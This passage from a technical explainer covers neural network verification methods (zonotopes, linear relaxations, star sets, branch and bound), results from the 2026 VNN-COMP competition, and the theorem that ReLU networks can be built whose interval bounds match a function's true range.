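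Zonotopes take more memory than intervals, since every unstable ReLU adds an unknown. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and a first layer of 1,000 unstable ReLUs, each neuron in the next layer can need 1,784 coefficients instead of two bounds. This is manageable on modern hardware. CORA and PyRAT both use zonotopes, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers.

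### The triangle relaxation

The smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph on $[l, u]$ is a triangle with half the area of the parallelogram. Three inequalities describe it:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The first two constraints require the output to be at least 0 and at least $z$, the two values a ReLU can return. The third requires it to lie on or below the straight line between the endpoints of the graph. Together they form a convex relaxation, because they replace the exact condition $y = \max(0, z)$ with a weaker one that describes a convex set.

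For $N$, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. Their upper lines are

$$y_1 \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2}, \qquad y_2 \le \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2}$$

Adding them gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. Since $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_2 \ge 0$, the relaxation recovers the true range $[0, 1]$.

The gain can be much larger. The steep function $B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x - 1)$ has true range $[0, 1]$ on the input interval $[0, 1]$, but interval analysis gives $[-999, 1000]$. The first ReLU is stable on this interval and returns $1000x$. The input of the second lies in $[-1, 999]$, so its output $y$ is at most $999x$, which gives $B(x) = 1000x - y \ge x \ge 0$. Since $y \ge 1000x - 1$, we also have $B(x) \le 1$, so both bounds are exact.

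In a larger network, we can find the bounds by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The program has a variable for every neuron and needs input bounds $l$ and $u$ for every unstable ReLU. Computing the tightest $l$ and $u$ takes two more linear programs per neuron, which is slow on large networks.

### Linear bounds for each neuron

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid the linear programs. They keep only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each ReLU:

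$$\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper bound is the top edge of the triangle. The lower bound is a line through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is sound. To bound an output from above, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
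3. Substitute the affine layer before them, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's ReLUs, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the input box. This is easy because each input can be set separately to one end of its interval.

The method avoids the error that interval analysis introduces on $N$ because matching terms cancel before the verifier substitutes numbers. Almost all the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. However, the verifier must repeat the backward pass for every layer to obtain $l$ and $u$, so if the layers have equal width, the time grows roughly with the square of the depth.

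A fixed rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u > -l$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines but doesn't always give the best final bound. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 + x_2$ also computes the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With slope $\alpha$, its lower bound is $(2\alpha - 1)(x_1 - x_2)$. This can be as low as −1 if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, but is always 0 if $\alpha = \tfrac12$. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent.

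The table compares these methods on four small examples. In every row, the linear bounds with the best slopes equal the triangle bounds.

| Network and input region | True range | Intervals | Zonotopes | Linear bounds, fixed slopes | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ on the unit square | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 + x_2$ on the unit square | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
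| $B$ on $[0, 1]$ | [0, 1] | [−999, 1000] | [0, 1.999] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| $B$ on $[-1, 1]$ | [0, 1] | [−999, 1000] | about [−500, 501] | [−999, 1000] | [−499.5, 500.5] |

In the last row, even the triangle bound is off by about 500, because both ReLUs are unstable and each has its own triangle. At $x = 0.001$ the first ReLU returns 1, but its triangle allows outputs up to 500.5, while the second ReLU can return 0. The triangle is the tightest convex set for a single ReLU, so a tighter bound must either relate several ReLUs to each other or split the problem into subproblems.

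Errors also accumulate with depth. Suppose the next layer of a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(N - 1.2)$. The true output is always 0, because $N$ never exceeds 1. But if interval analysis has returned $[0, 2]$ for $N$, the verifier computes an input range of $[-1.2, 0.8]$ for this ReLU, so it treats the ReLU as unstable and bounds its output by $[0, 0.8]$. Later layers can amplify this error.

The same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how many of its ReLUs are unstable. For every $z$,

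$$z = 2.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5 - z)$$

so a stable neuron whose input lies between 2 and 3 can be rewritten with two unstable ReLUs without changing any output. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from a tool, Relusplitter, that destabilises neurons in existing networks while preserving the function they compute. It exists because many older test problems had become too easy.

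### Star sets

A star set also describes points as a centre plus combinations of basis vectors, but it allows any linear inequalities on the coefficients:

$$\{\, c + V a \;:\; P a \le q \,\}$$

The computer stores the centre $c$, the basis vectors $V$, and the inequalities $P$ and $q$. An affine layer changes $c$ and $V$ but not the inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which every coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

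Star sets can represent an unstable ReLU exactly. We cut the star along $z = 0$, adding $z \ge 0$ to the inequalities of one part and $z \le 0$ to those of the other. The ReLU is then stable on both parts. For $N$, cutting at $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ also fixes the sign of $x_2 - x_1$, so we get two stars instead of four. The union of all final stars is the exact output set. This approach can also return the complete set of inputs that violate a property, which the verifier NNV uses to describe failures. However, the number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU, and deciding whether a ReLU is unstable requires solving linear programs.

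Alternatively, we can keep a single star by adding one coefficient for the ReLU's output and constraining it with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. This is as loose as the triangle relaxation. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries approximate star sets, and uses exact ones only if the approximations fail and time remains.

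### Quadratic constraints

A ReLU can also be described exactly without cases if we allow products:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) = 0$$

The last condition forces $y$ to equal either 0 or $z$. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, use constraints like these to bound a network's outputs by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation whose unknown is a matrix. They collect the inputs, the outputs of all hidden neurons and the constant 1 in one long vector $\xi$, and look for matrices that satisfy

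$$M_x + M_\sigma + M_y \preceq 0$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that $\xi^\top (M_x + M_\sigma + M_y)\, \xi$ is never positive. The matrix $M_x$ combines the constraints on the inputs with nonnegative weights, so $\xi^\top M_x \xi \ge 0$ for every permitted input. $M_\sigma$ does the same for the activations. It follows that $\xi^\top M_y \xi \le 0$ on every actual run, and $M_y$ is chosen so that this inequality is the desired bound on the output. Affine layers lose nothing because the weights of the network enter the matrices directly.

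For $N$ we can write down such a proof by hand. With $d = x_1 - x_2$,

$$2(1 - y_1 - y_2) = (1 - d^2) + \tfrac12(1 + d - 2y_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - d - 2y_2)^2 + 2y_1(d - y_1) + 2y_2(-d - y_2)$$

The first term on the right is nonnegative on the unit square, the squared terms are nonnegative everywhere, and the ReLU conditions make the last two terms 0. So $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. A solver searches automatically for the weights, such as the two halves here.

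The matrix contains entries for products of different neurons, so the method can use relations between neurons that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle. Khalife and colleagues tighten their bounds for ReLU networks this way, by coupling blocks of ReLUs. But the matrix inequality is sufficient, not necessary, so the method can't prove some true bounds. The matrix can also be too large, since a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100 million entries.

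Smooth activations such as tanh cannot be described exactly by a few quadratic inequalities. Khalife and colleagues fit candidate inequalities to sampled points of the graph. An inequality that holds at all the samples can still fail between them, so they then prove each one separately by writing an expression as a sum of squares. For tanh, they first replace the function with polynomials whose maximum error is known.

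### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, we can divide the region and bound each part. For example, we can cut the unit square into four equal boxes and apply the plain interval rules to $N$ on each.

- If both inputs lie in $[0, 0.5]$, or both in $[0.5, 1]$, each difference lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Each ReLU then returns a value in $[0, 0.5]$, and the sum lies in $[0, 1]$.
- If $x_1$ lies in $[0.5, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$, then $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2 - x_1$ in $[-1, 0]$. The second ReLU returns 0, and the sum again lies in $[0, 1]$. Exchanging the inputs gives the last box.

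Every point of the square is in one of the boxes, so the output is at most 1 on the whole square. This proves the claim that the output is at most 1.5, which interval analysis could not prove on the undivided square.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier starts by computing a bound for the whole region. If the bound proves the property, the verifier is done with that region. If a tested point in the region violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and does the same for each part. The property is proved for the whole region once it is proved for every part.

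Splitting the input into smaller boxes works well for networks with few inputs. The error of interval analysis shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes, so repeated splitting eventually proves any property that holds with some margin, but it may never finish if there is no margin. For the network $x + (-x)$, interval analysis returns $[-w, w]$ on every box of width $w$, so no finite number of splits proves that the output is at most 0. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for five inputs and $2^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, which is far too many to check.

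Splitting a ReLU creates one case with $z \ge 0$ and another with $z \le 0$, as with exact star sets. For $B$ on $[-1, 1]$, the hardest row of the table, splitting the first ReLU reduces the error from about 500 to zero. When $x \le 0$, both ReLUs return 0, and when $x \ge 0$, the triangle gives exactly $[0, 1]$. Interval analysis with repeated halving of the input would need more than 16,000 boxes just to prove that $B$ is at most 1.1.

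The verifier must use the new condition $z \ge 0$, which generally cuts off a slanted part of the input box. A linear program can include this condition directly. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, gets the same effect with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. When $z \ge 0$, $f - \beta z$ is never larger than $f$, so any lower bound on $f - \beta z$ over the whole box is also a lower bound on $f$ wherever $z \ge 0$. For example, suppose $f$ and $z$ both equal $x_1 - x_2$, which can be as low as −1 on the unit square. With $\beta = 1$, $f - \beta z$ is 0 everywhere, which gives the correct lower bound of 0 on $f$ when $z \ge 0$.

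Repeated ReLU splitting gives a complete verifier, meaning that it always ends with a proof or a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic. It must end because a network with $n$ unstable ReLUs has at most $2^n$ sign combinations. Fixing all the signs makes the network affine on a region defined by linear inequalities, and a linear program then finds the exact maximum there or shows that the region is empty. For 300 unstable ReLUs, $2^n$ is about $10^{90}$, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical verifiers rely on closing most branches after a few splits.

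Albarghouthi distinguishes constraint-based verification, which is complete, from abstraction-based verification, which is approximate. Modern tools combine them because tighter approximate bounds let a complete search stop sooner. NeuralSAT also borrows an idea from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of signs leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT adds a rule that excludes it from the rest of the search.

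### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, uses 45 neural networks that are the field's best-known safety case. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five advisories, from "do nothing" to a strong turn left or right. Researchers test these networks for ten properties, one of which is that "do nothing" scores below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow.

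Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote those properties for Reluplex, the verifier they presented in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs one violating pair at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the same pair keeps needing repairs. Many ReLUs never need a split, which made it feasible to verify networks of this size for the first time. Even so, Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

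The current benchmark applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them within the 116-second limit, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Not counting start-up time, PyRAT needed less than two seconds for most problems. It took 25.4 seconds on one of the hardest, which α,β-CROWN solved in 3.9. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware, as all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

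Much of the rest comes from better bounds combined with splitting. The entry SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because this deliberately minimal tool attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. Its attacks found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, but it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs for these networks need more than one pass of linear bounds.

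Two new problem sets concern pairs of runs of ACAS Xu networks. One consists of 50 monotonicity claims, all of which are false.

### The verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. By 2026, the competition had grown to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 problems in a smaller second track.

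Vibecheck came second, which is surprising because Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described above, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and branch and bound. None of its main-track answers was judged wrong.

The share solved varies greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
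|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 |

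A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN verified every property of it. Those properties concern small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their problems. The traffic-sign networks round weights or activations to ±1. No tool proved any property of them, and the 36 problems that were solved all had counterexamples.

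These shares also depend on how the proposers of each benchmark selected the problems. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, and removed properties that basic linear bounds could prove. Another benchmark uses networks that were trained to be easy to certify, but deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems in this benchmark, but timed out on 5% of the full set of 60,000 robustness problems for the same networks.

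One of α,β-CROWN's answers was judged incorrect, as were 94 of NeuralSAT's and 58 of nnenum's. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Programming errors and rounding can make a supposedly sound verifier unsound. ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than the overall winner. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, warns that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because the team removed most properties with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence.

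SobolBox, another entry, declares a property true if extensive sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. It still solved all 60 problems in one benchmark and all 32 in another, without a penalty. A tool with no proof method can therefore get a perfect score if the benchmark is easy enough.

### The distance to large language models

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Some open models have since reached a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. The gap is even larger for transformers, the type of network that language models use. The largest image-classifying transformers in the competition have about 76,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is more than two million times larger. It has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, while the verified classifiers have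 two or three layers and three heads. Their designers reduced them to this size and replaced one standard operation to make verification feasible. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Transformers are also hard to bound because their attention heads multiply computed quantities by each other, whereas an affine layer multiplies its inputs by constants. Both factors in an attention product vary over the input region, so a verifier has to approximate these products as well as the activations.

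The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that runs on a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence and its rephrasings into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains these lists and checks that the classifier gives every point in the box the same class. One of the benchmark's two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. A proof covers only sentences whose lists fall inside the box, and a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

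## Can a network always be built whose interval bounds match the true range?

The verifiers in the previous section tighten the bounds of a given network. We could instead keep the analysis that needs the least computation, plain interval arithmetic, and look for a network on which it gives tight bounds. Networks that compute the same function can have very different interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function, and any error above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the function's true range to within that error. Their theorem extends a much older one about single inputs.

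### The classical theorem

According to the universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Let $C$ be a compact set of inputs, which means that it is bounded and contains its boundary. For every continuous function $f$ from $C$ to the real numbers and every $\delta > 0$, there is a network

$$N(x) = \sum_{j} c_j\, t(w_j \cdot x + b_j) \quad \text{with} \quad |N(x) - f(x)| \le \delta \ \text{ for all } x \in C$$

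Here $t$ is the activation function. The constants and the number of neurons depend on $f$ and $\delta$. The theorem sets no limit on the number of neurons and gives no method for training them.

A ReLU network with a single input can approximate $f$ by joining points on the graph of $f$ with straight lines. Each change of slope takes one ReLU, and closer points give a smaller error. For $x^2$ on $[0, 1]$, five pieces of equal width give an error of 0.01.

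Early versions of the theorem dealt with particular kinds of activation. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved it for every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. This leaves out ReLU, which is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because, if $t$ has degree $d$, every term of the sum is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the inputs, and so is the sum, however many neurons the layer has. For example, a layer of squaring units can only compute quadratic functions.

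### From points to sets

Suppose $N$ is within $\delta$ of $f$ at every input in $C$, and let $S$ be any nonempty subset of $C$. Every member of $f(S)$ equals $f(x)$ for some $x$ in $S$, and $N(x)$ is a member of $N(S)$ within $\delta$ of it. Every member of $N(S)$ equals $N(x)$ for some $x$ in $S$, and $f(x)$ is a member of $f(S)$ within $\delta$ of it. Therefore

$$d_H\big(f(S), N(S)\big) \le \delta$$

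The set $S$ can have any shape. If it is a box, the two output ranges differ by at most $\delta$ at each end.

So the classical theorem already covers exact output sets. Baader and colleagues note that it is enough if a complete verifier analyses the network. But complete verification can take exponential time, and the theorem does not guarantee that a faster method will give tight bounds.

### Two networks for one ramp

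Consider the function that equals 1 for $x \le 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and stays at 0 after that. Both of these networks compute it exactly:

$$n_1(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

$$n_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$$

On the input interval $[0, 2]$, the true output range is $[0, 1]$. The interval rules give

$$n_1^{\#}([0, 2]) = 1 - [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [-1, 2]$$

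$$n_2^{\#}([0, 2]) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - [0, 2]) = \mathrm{ReLU}([-1, 1]) = [0, 1]$$

In $n_1$, the input appears in two terms that partly cancel, and interval analysis does not account for this cancellation. The bounds get looser as the box grows. On $[0, K]$ with $K \ge 1$, they are $[1 - K, K]$. In $n_2$, the input appears only once and every operation on it is either non-decreasing or non-increasing, so the bounds are exact on every interval. Baader and colleagues make the same point with a different pair of networks for this ramp.

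The network $n_1$ is a weighted sum over one hidden layer, the form that the classical theorem provides. It has no pointwise error, so a more accurate approximation would not help.

### The theorem for intervals

Baader and colleagues prove the following. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a compact set $C$, and let $\delta > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network $N$ such that, for every box $B$ inside $C$,

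$$[\,l + \delta,\; u - \delta\,] \;\subseteq\; N^{\#}(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,]$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the least and greatest values of $f$ on $B$. A single network has to work for all the infinitely many boxes, whatever their size. If $u - l < 2\delta$, the set on the left is empty and the left inclusion says nothing.

The right inclusion limits how loose the bounds can be. All the difficulty is in proving it, because it implies the left inclusion. For a box that is a single point $x$, the right inclusion gives $|N(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$, which is the classical theorem. The network's output is therefore at most $l + \delta$ where $f$ is lowest on $B$ and at least $u - \delta$ where $f$ is highest. Interval analysis is sound, so $N^{\#}(B)$ contains both outputs and everything between them.

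The interval $N^{\#}(B)$ contains every output of $N$ on $B$, so a proof based on it is valid for the network. The interval can miss outputs of $f$ by up to $\delta$, because $N$ only approximates $f$. To prove something about $f$, we have to widen the interval by $\delta$ at each end.

### Why a fine grid of inputs is not enough

The usual way to approximate a function is to divide its domain into small cells. With one input, we can give every grid point a "hat", a function that equals 1 at that point and falls in straight lines to 0 at the two neighbouring points. We then multiply each hat by the value of $f$ at its grid point and add the results. At most two hats are nonzero at any input, so the sum is the straight-line approximation from before.

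Wang and colleagues point out that this does not work for boxes that span several cells. For example, with a grid spacing of 0.1, the constant function $f = 1$ on $[0, 1]$ uses 11 hats, which add up to exactly 1 at every input. But each hat takes every value from 0 to 1 on the box $[0, 1]$, so interval analysis returns $[0, 11]$ for their sum even if it bounds each hat perfectly. A finer grid widens the bound further, to $[0, 101]$ for a spacing of 0.01.

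### Slicing the output

Baader and colleagues solve this problem by dividing up the range of $f$ as well as its domain. Let $\xi_0$ be the least value of $f$, and mark off the heights $\xi_k = \xi_0 + k\,\delta/2$ until they reach its greatest value. (If they do not land on it exactly, a slightly smaller $\delta$ fixes this.) Slice $k$ is the part of $f$ between the heights $\xi_k$ and $\xi_{k+1}$:

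$$f_k(x) = \min\big\{\max\{f(x) - \xi_k,\; 0\},\; \delta/2\big\}$$

The slice is empty, with value 0, where $f$ lies below it, and full, with value $\delta/2$, where $f$ lies above it. At every input, $\xi_0$ plus the sum of the slices equals $f$. The network replaces each slice with a subnetwork $n_k$ whose output lies between 0 and 1:

$$N(x) = \xi_0 + \frac{\delta}{2} \sum_k n_k(x)$$

No input makes all the hats equal 1 at once, so the upper bound of 11 is unattainable. Interval analysis also treats the slices as independent, but this does little harm because they rise and fall together. Where $f$ is highest on a box, every slice up to that height is full, and where $f$ is lowest, every slice above that height is empty. The extreme combinations that interval analysis allows therefore nearly occur.

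For the proof to work, each $n_k$ must satisfy three conditions on every box $B$:

- $n_k^{\#}(B) = [1, 1]$ if $f \ge \xi_{k+2}$ everywhere on $B$.
- $n_k^{\#}(B) = [0, 0]$ if $f \le \xi_{k-1}$ everywhere on $B$.
- $n_k^{\#}(B)$ always lies within $[0, 1]$.

In other words, the bounds for a slice must be exact whenever $f$ stays at least one slice height away from it.

### Building a slice from bumps

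Since $f$ is continuous on a compact set, it is uniformly continuous, so we can choose a whole number $M$ large enough that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ when no coordinate changes by more than $1/M$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance, any $M \ge 2L/\delta$ will do. The points whose coordinates are all multiples of $1/M$ form a grid. A grid box is any box with its corners on the grid, so it can span many cells.

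Each grid box $c$ gets a bump $\varphi_c$, which equals 1 on $c$ and falls to 0 within one grid step outside it. Write $\mathrm{clip}(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$, which replaces numbers above 1 with 1. In one dimension, the bump for $c = [a, b]$ is

$$\varphi_c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min\{\,\mathrm{clip}(4M(x - a) + 1),\; \mathrm{clip}(4M(b - x) + 1)\,\}\big)$$

With $m$ inputs, the minimum runs over two such terms per coordinate. A small network computes the minimum of two numbers:

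$$\min(x, y) = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)\big)$$

Interval analysis is not exact on this network. If $x = 0$ and $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$, then $\min(x, y)$ is 0, but the interval rules give an upper bound of $\tfrac12$. The error matters outside $c$, where one term is low and should bring the bump down to 0. If that term is at most $d$ and the others are at most 1, each minimum can raise the bound from $d$ to $(1 + d)/2$.

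The steep slope of the bump makes up for this. One grid step outside $[a, b]$, one of the terms is at most $1 - 4 = -3$. The minimum raises this bound to $-1$, still negative, so the outer ReLU returns 0. With ten inputs, the 20 terms take five rounds to combine in pairs. The construction then uses a slope of $64M$, so the low term starts at $-63$ and its bound rises to $-31$, $-15$, $-7$, $-3$ and finally $-1$. Interval analysis therefore gives $[1, 1]$ for $\varphi_c$ on every box inside $c$, and $[0, 0]$ on every box at least one grid step away. On any other box, it gives an interval within $[0, 1]$.

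For slice $k$, take every box on which $f \ge \xi_{k+2}$ and find the smallest grid box around it. Let $\Delta_k$ be the collection of these grid boxes. It is finite, since the grid has finitely many boxes. The subnetwork for the slice adds their bumps and clips the sum:

$$n_k(x) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{c \in \Delta_k} \varphi_c(x)\Big)$$

The bounds of $n_k$ lie within $[0, 1]$ because no bump has a negative lower bound and the sum is clipped at 1. The other two conditions each require a short argument.

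1. Suppose $f \ge \xi_{k+2}$ on $B$. Then $\Delta_k$ contains a grid box around $B$, and interval analysis gives its bump exactly $[1, 1]$. The other bumps can only add to this, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping returns $[1, 1]$.
2. Suppose $f \le \xi_{k-1}$ on $B$, and let $c$ be a grid box in $\Delta_k$. Every point of $c$ is within one grid step of a point where $f \ge \xi_{k+2}$, so $f \ge \xi_{k+1}$ on $c$. Going one more step outwards lowers this to $\xi_k$ at worst. $B$ cannot reach this region, because $f$ is lower there. All the bumps are therefore $[0, 0]$ on $B$, and so is their sum.

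Step 1 shows why single cells are not enough. If $\Delta_k$ contained only cells, a box spanning two of them would give both bumps the interval $[0, 1]$, so the lower bound of the sum would be 0 even though the slice is full at every point of the box.

### Where the precision goes

We can now bound the whole network on a box $B$. Let $l$ lie between $\xi_p$ and $\xi_{p+1}$, and let $u$ lie between $\xi_q$ and $\xi_{q+1}$. Interval analysis gives $[1, 1]$ for the slices up to $p - 2$ and $[0, 0]$ for those from $q + 2$ onwards. Each remaining slice contributes something within $[0, \delta/2]$. Adding everything up gives

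$$N^{\#}(B) \subseteq [\,\xi_{p-1},\; \xi_{q+2}\,] \subseteq [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,]$$

where the last step uses $l \le \xi_{p+1} = \xi_{p-1} + \delta$ and $u \ge \xi_q = \xi_{q+2} - \delta$. Only slices $p - 1$ and $p$ can make the lower bound too low, and only slices $q$ and $q + 1$ can make the upper bound too high. Each of them costs at most $\delta/2$, however large the box is.

Baader and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = -x^3 + 3x$ on $[-2, 2]$, which ranges from −2 to 2. Setting $\delta = 8/5$ gives five slices of height $4/5$. On the box $[-1, 1]$, where $f$ takes all its values, interval analysis of the network gives $[-2, 6/5]$. The table shows how to get this result and adds two smaller boxes. The grid spacing of $1/12$ is fine enough because the slope of $f$ never exceeds 9 in magnitude.

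| | Heights | Box [−1, 1] | Box [0, 1] | Box [0.5, 0.7] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 0 | −2 to −1.2 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Slice 1 | −1.2 to −0.4 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Slice 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Slice 3 | 0.4 to 1.2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| Slice 4 | 1.2 to 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Bounds for the network | | [−2, 1.2] | [−1.2, 1.2] | [0.4, 0.4] |
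| True range of $f$ | | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [1.375, 1.757] |

Every interval endpoint is within 1.6 of the true value, as the theorem requires. The top slice has no bumps because $f$ would have to reach 2.8 to produce one, so the network's output never exceeds 1.2, even where $f$ equals 2. On $[0.5, 0.7]$ the network is constant and its interval is exact, so all the error there comes from the approximation of $f$. A smaller $\delta$ gives more, thinner slices and a smaller error.

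The proof so far assumes that the domain is a box. For any other compact domain, we can first use the Tietze extension theorem to extend $f$ continuously to a box containing the domain. If $f$ has several outputs, we build one network for each output.

Baader and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say that the result also holds for methods more precise than interval analysis. This is true of the triangle relaxation, whose bounds are never looser than interval bounds. It does not automatically follow for zonotopes, which can be looser than intervals on a single ReLU. The result does hold for a verifier that runs both zonotope and interval analysis and keeps the tighter bounds.

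### Other activation functions

Some smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, get ever closer to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so they cannot produce exact intervals like $[1, 1]$. Wang and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for a large class of activations, which they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different finite values on the left and on the right. It also counts as squashable if we can build such a function from copies of it, using sums and constants. The sigmoid and tanh level off by themselves. ReLU keeps growing on the right, but

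$$t(1 - t(-x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$$

is 0 up to $x = -1$, rises to 1 at $x = 0$ and stays there. This is the well-behaved network $n_2$ reflected left to right.

The same formula works for softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, and for ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ otherwise. Both grow without bound as $x$ increases and approach a finite value $a$ as $x$ decreases. When $x$ is large and positive, $t(-x)$ is close to $a$, so the formula approaches $t(1 - a)$. When $x$ is large and negative, $1 - t(-x)$ is also large and negative, so the formula approaches $a$. The limits are 0 and about 1.31 for softplus, and −1 and 2 for ELU. An affine operation then rescales them to 0 and 1.

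The interval theorem implies the classical one, so no polynomial activation can satisfy it. Some activations satisfy the condition of Leshno and colleagues but are not squashable. Sine, for example, is not a polynomial, so the classical theorem covers it, but sums and compositions of sines keep oscillating and never settle at two different values, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not apply.

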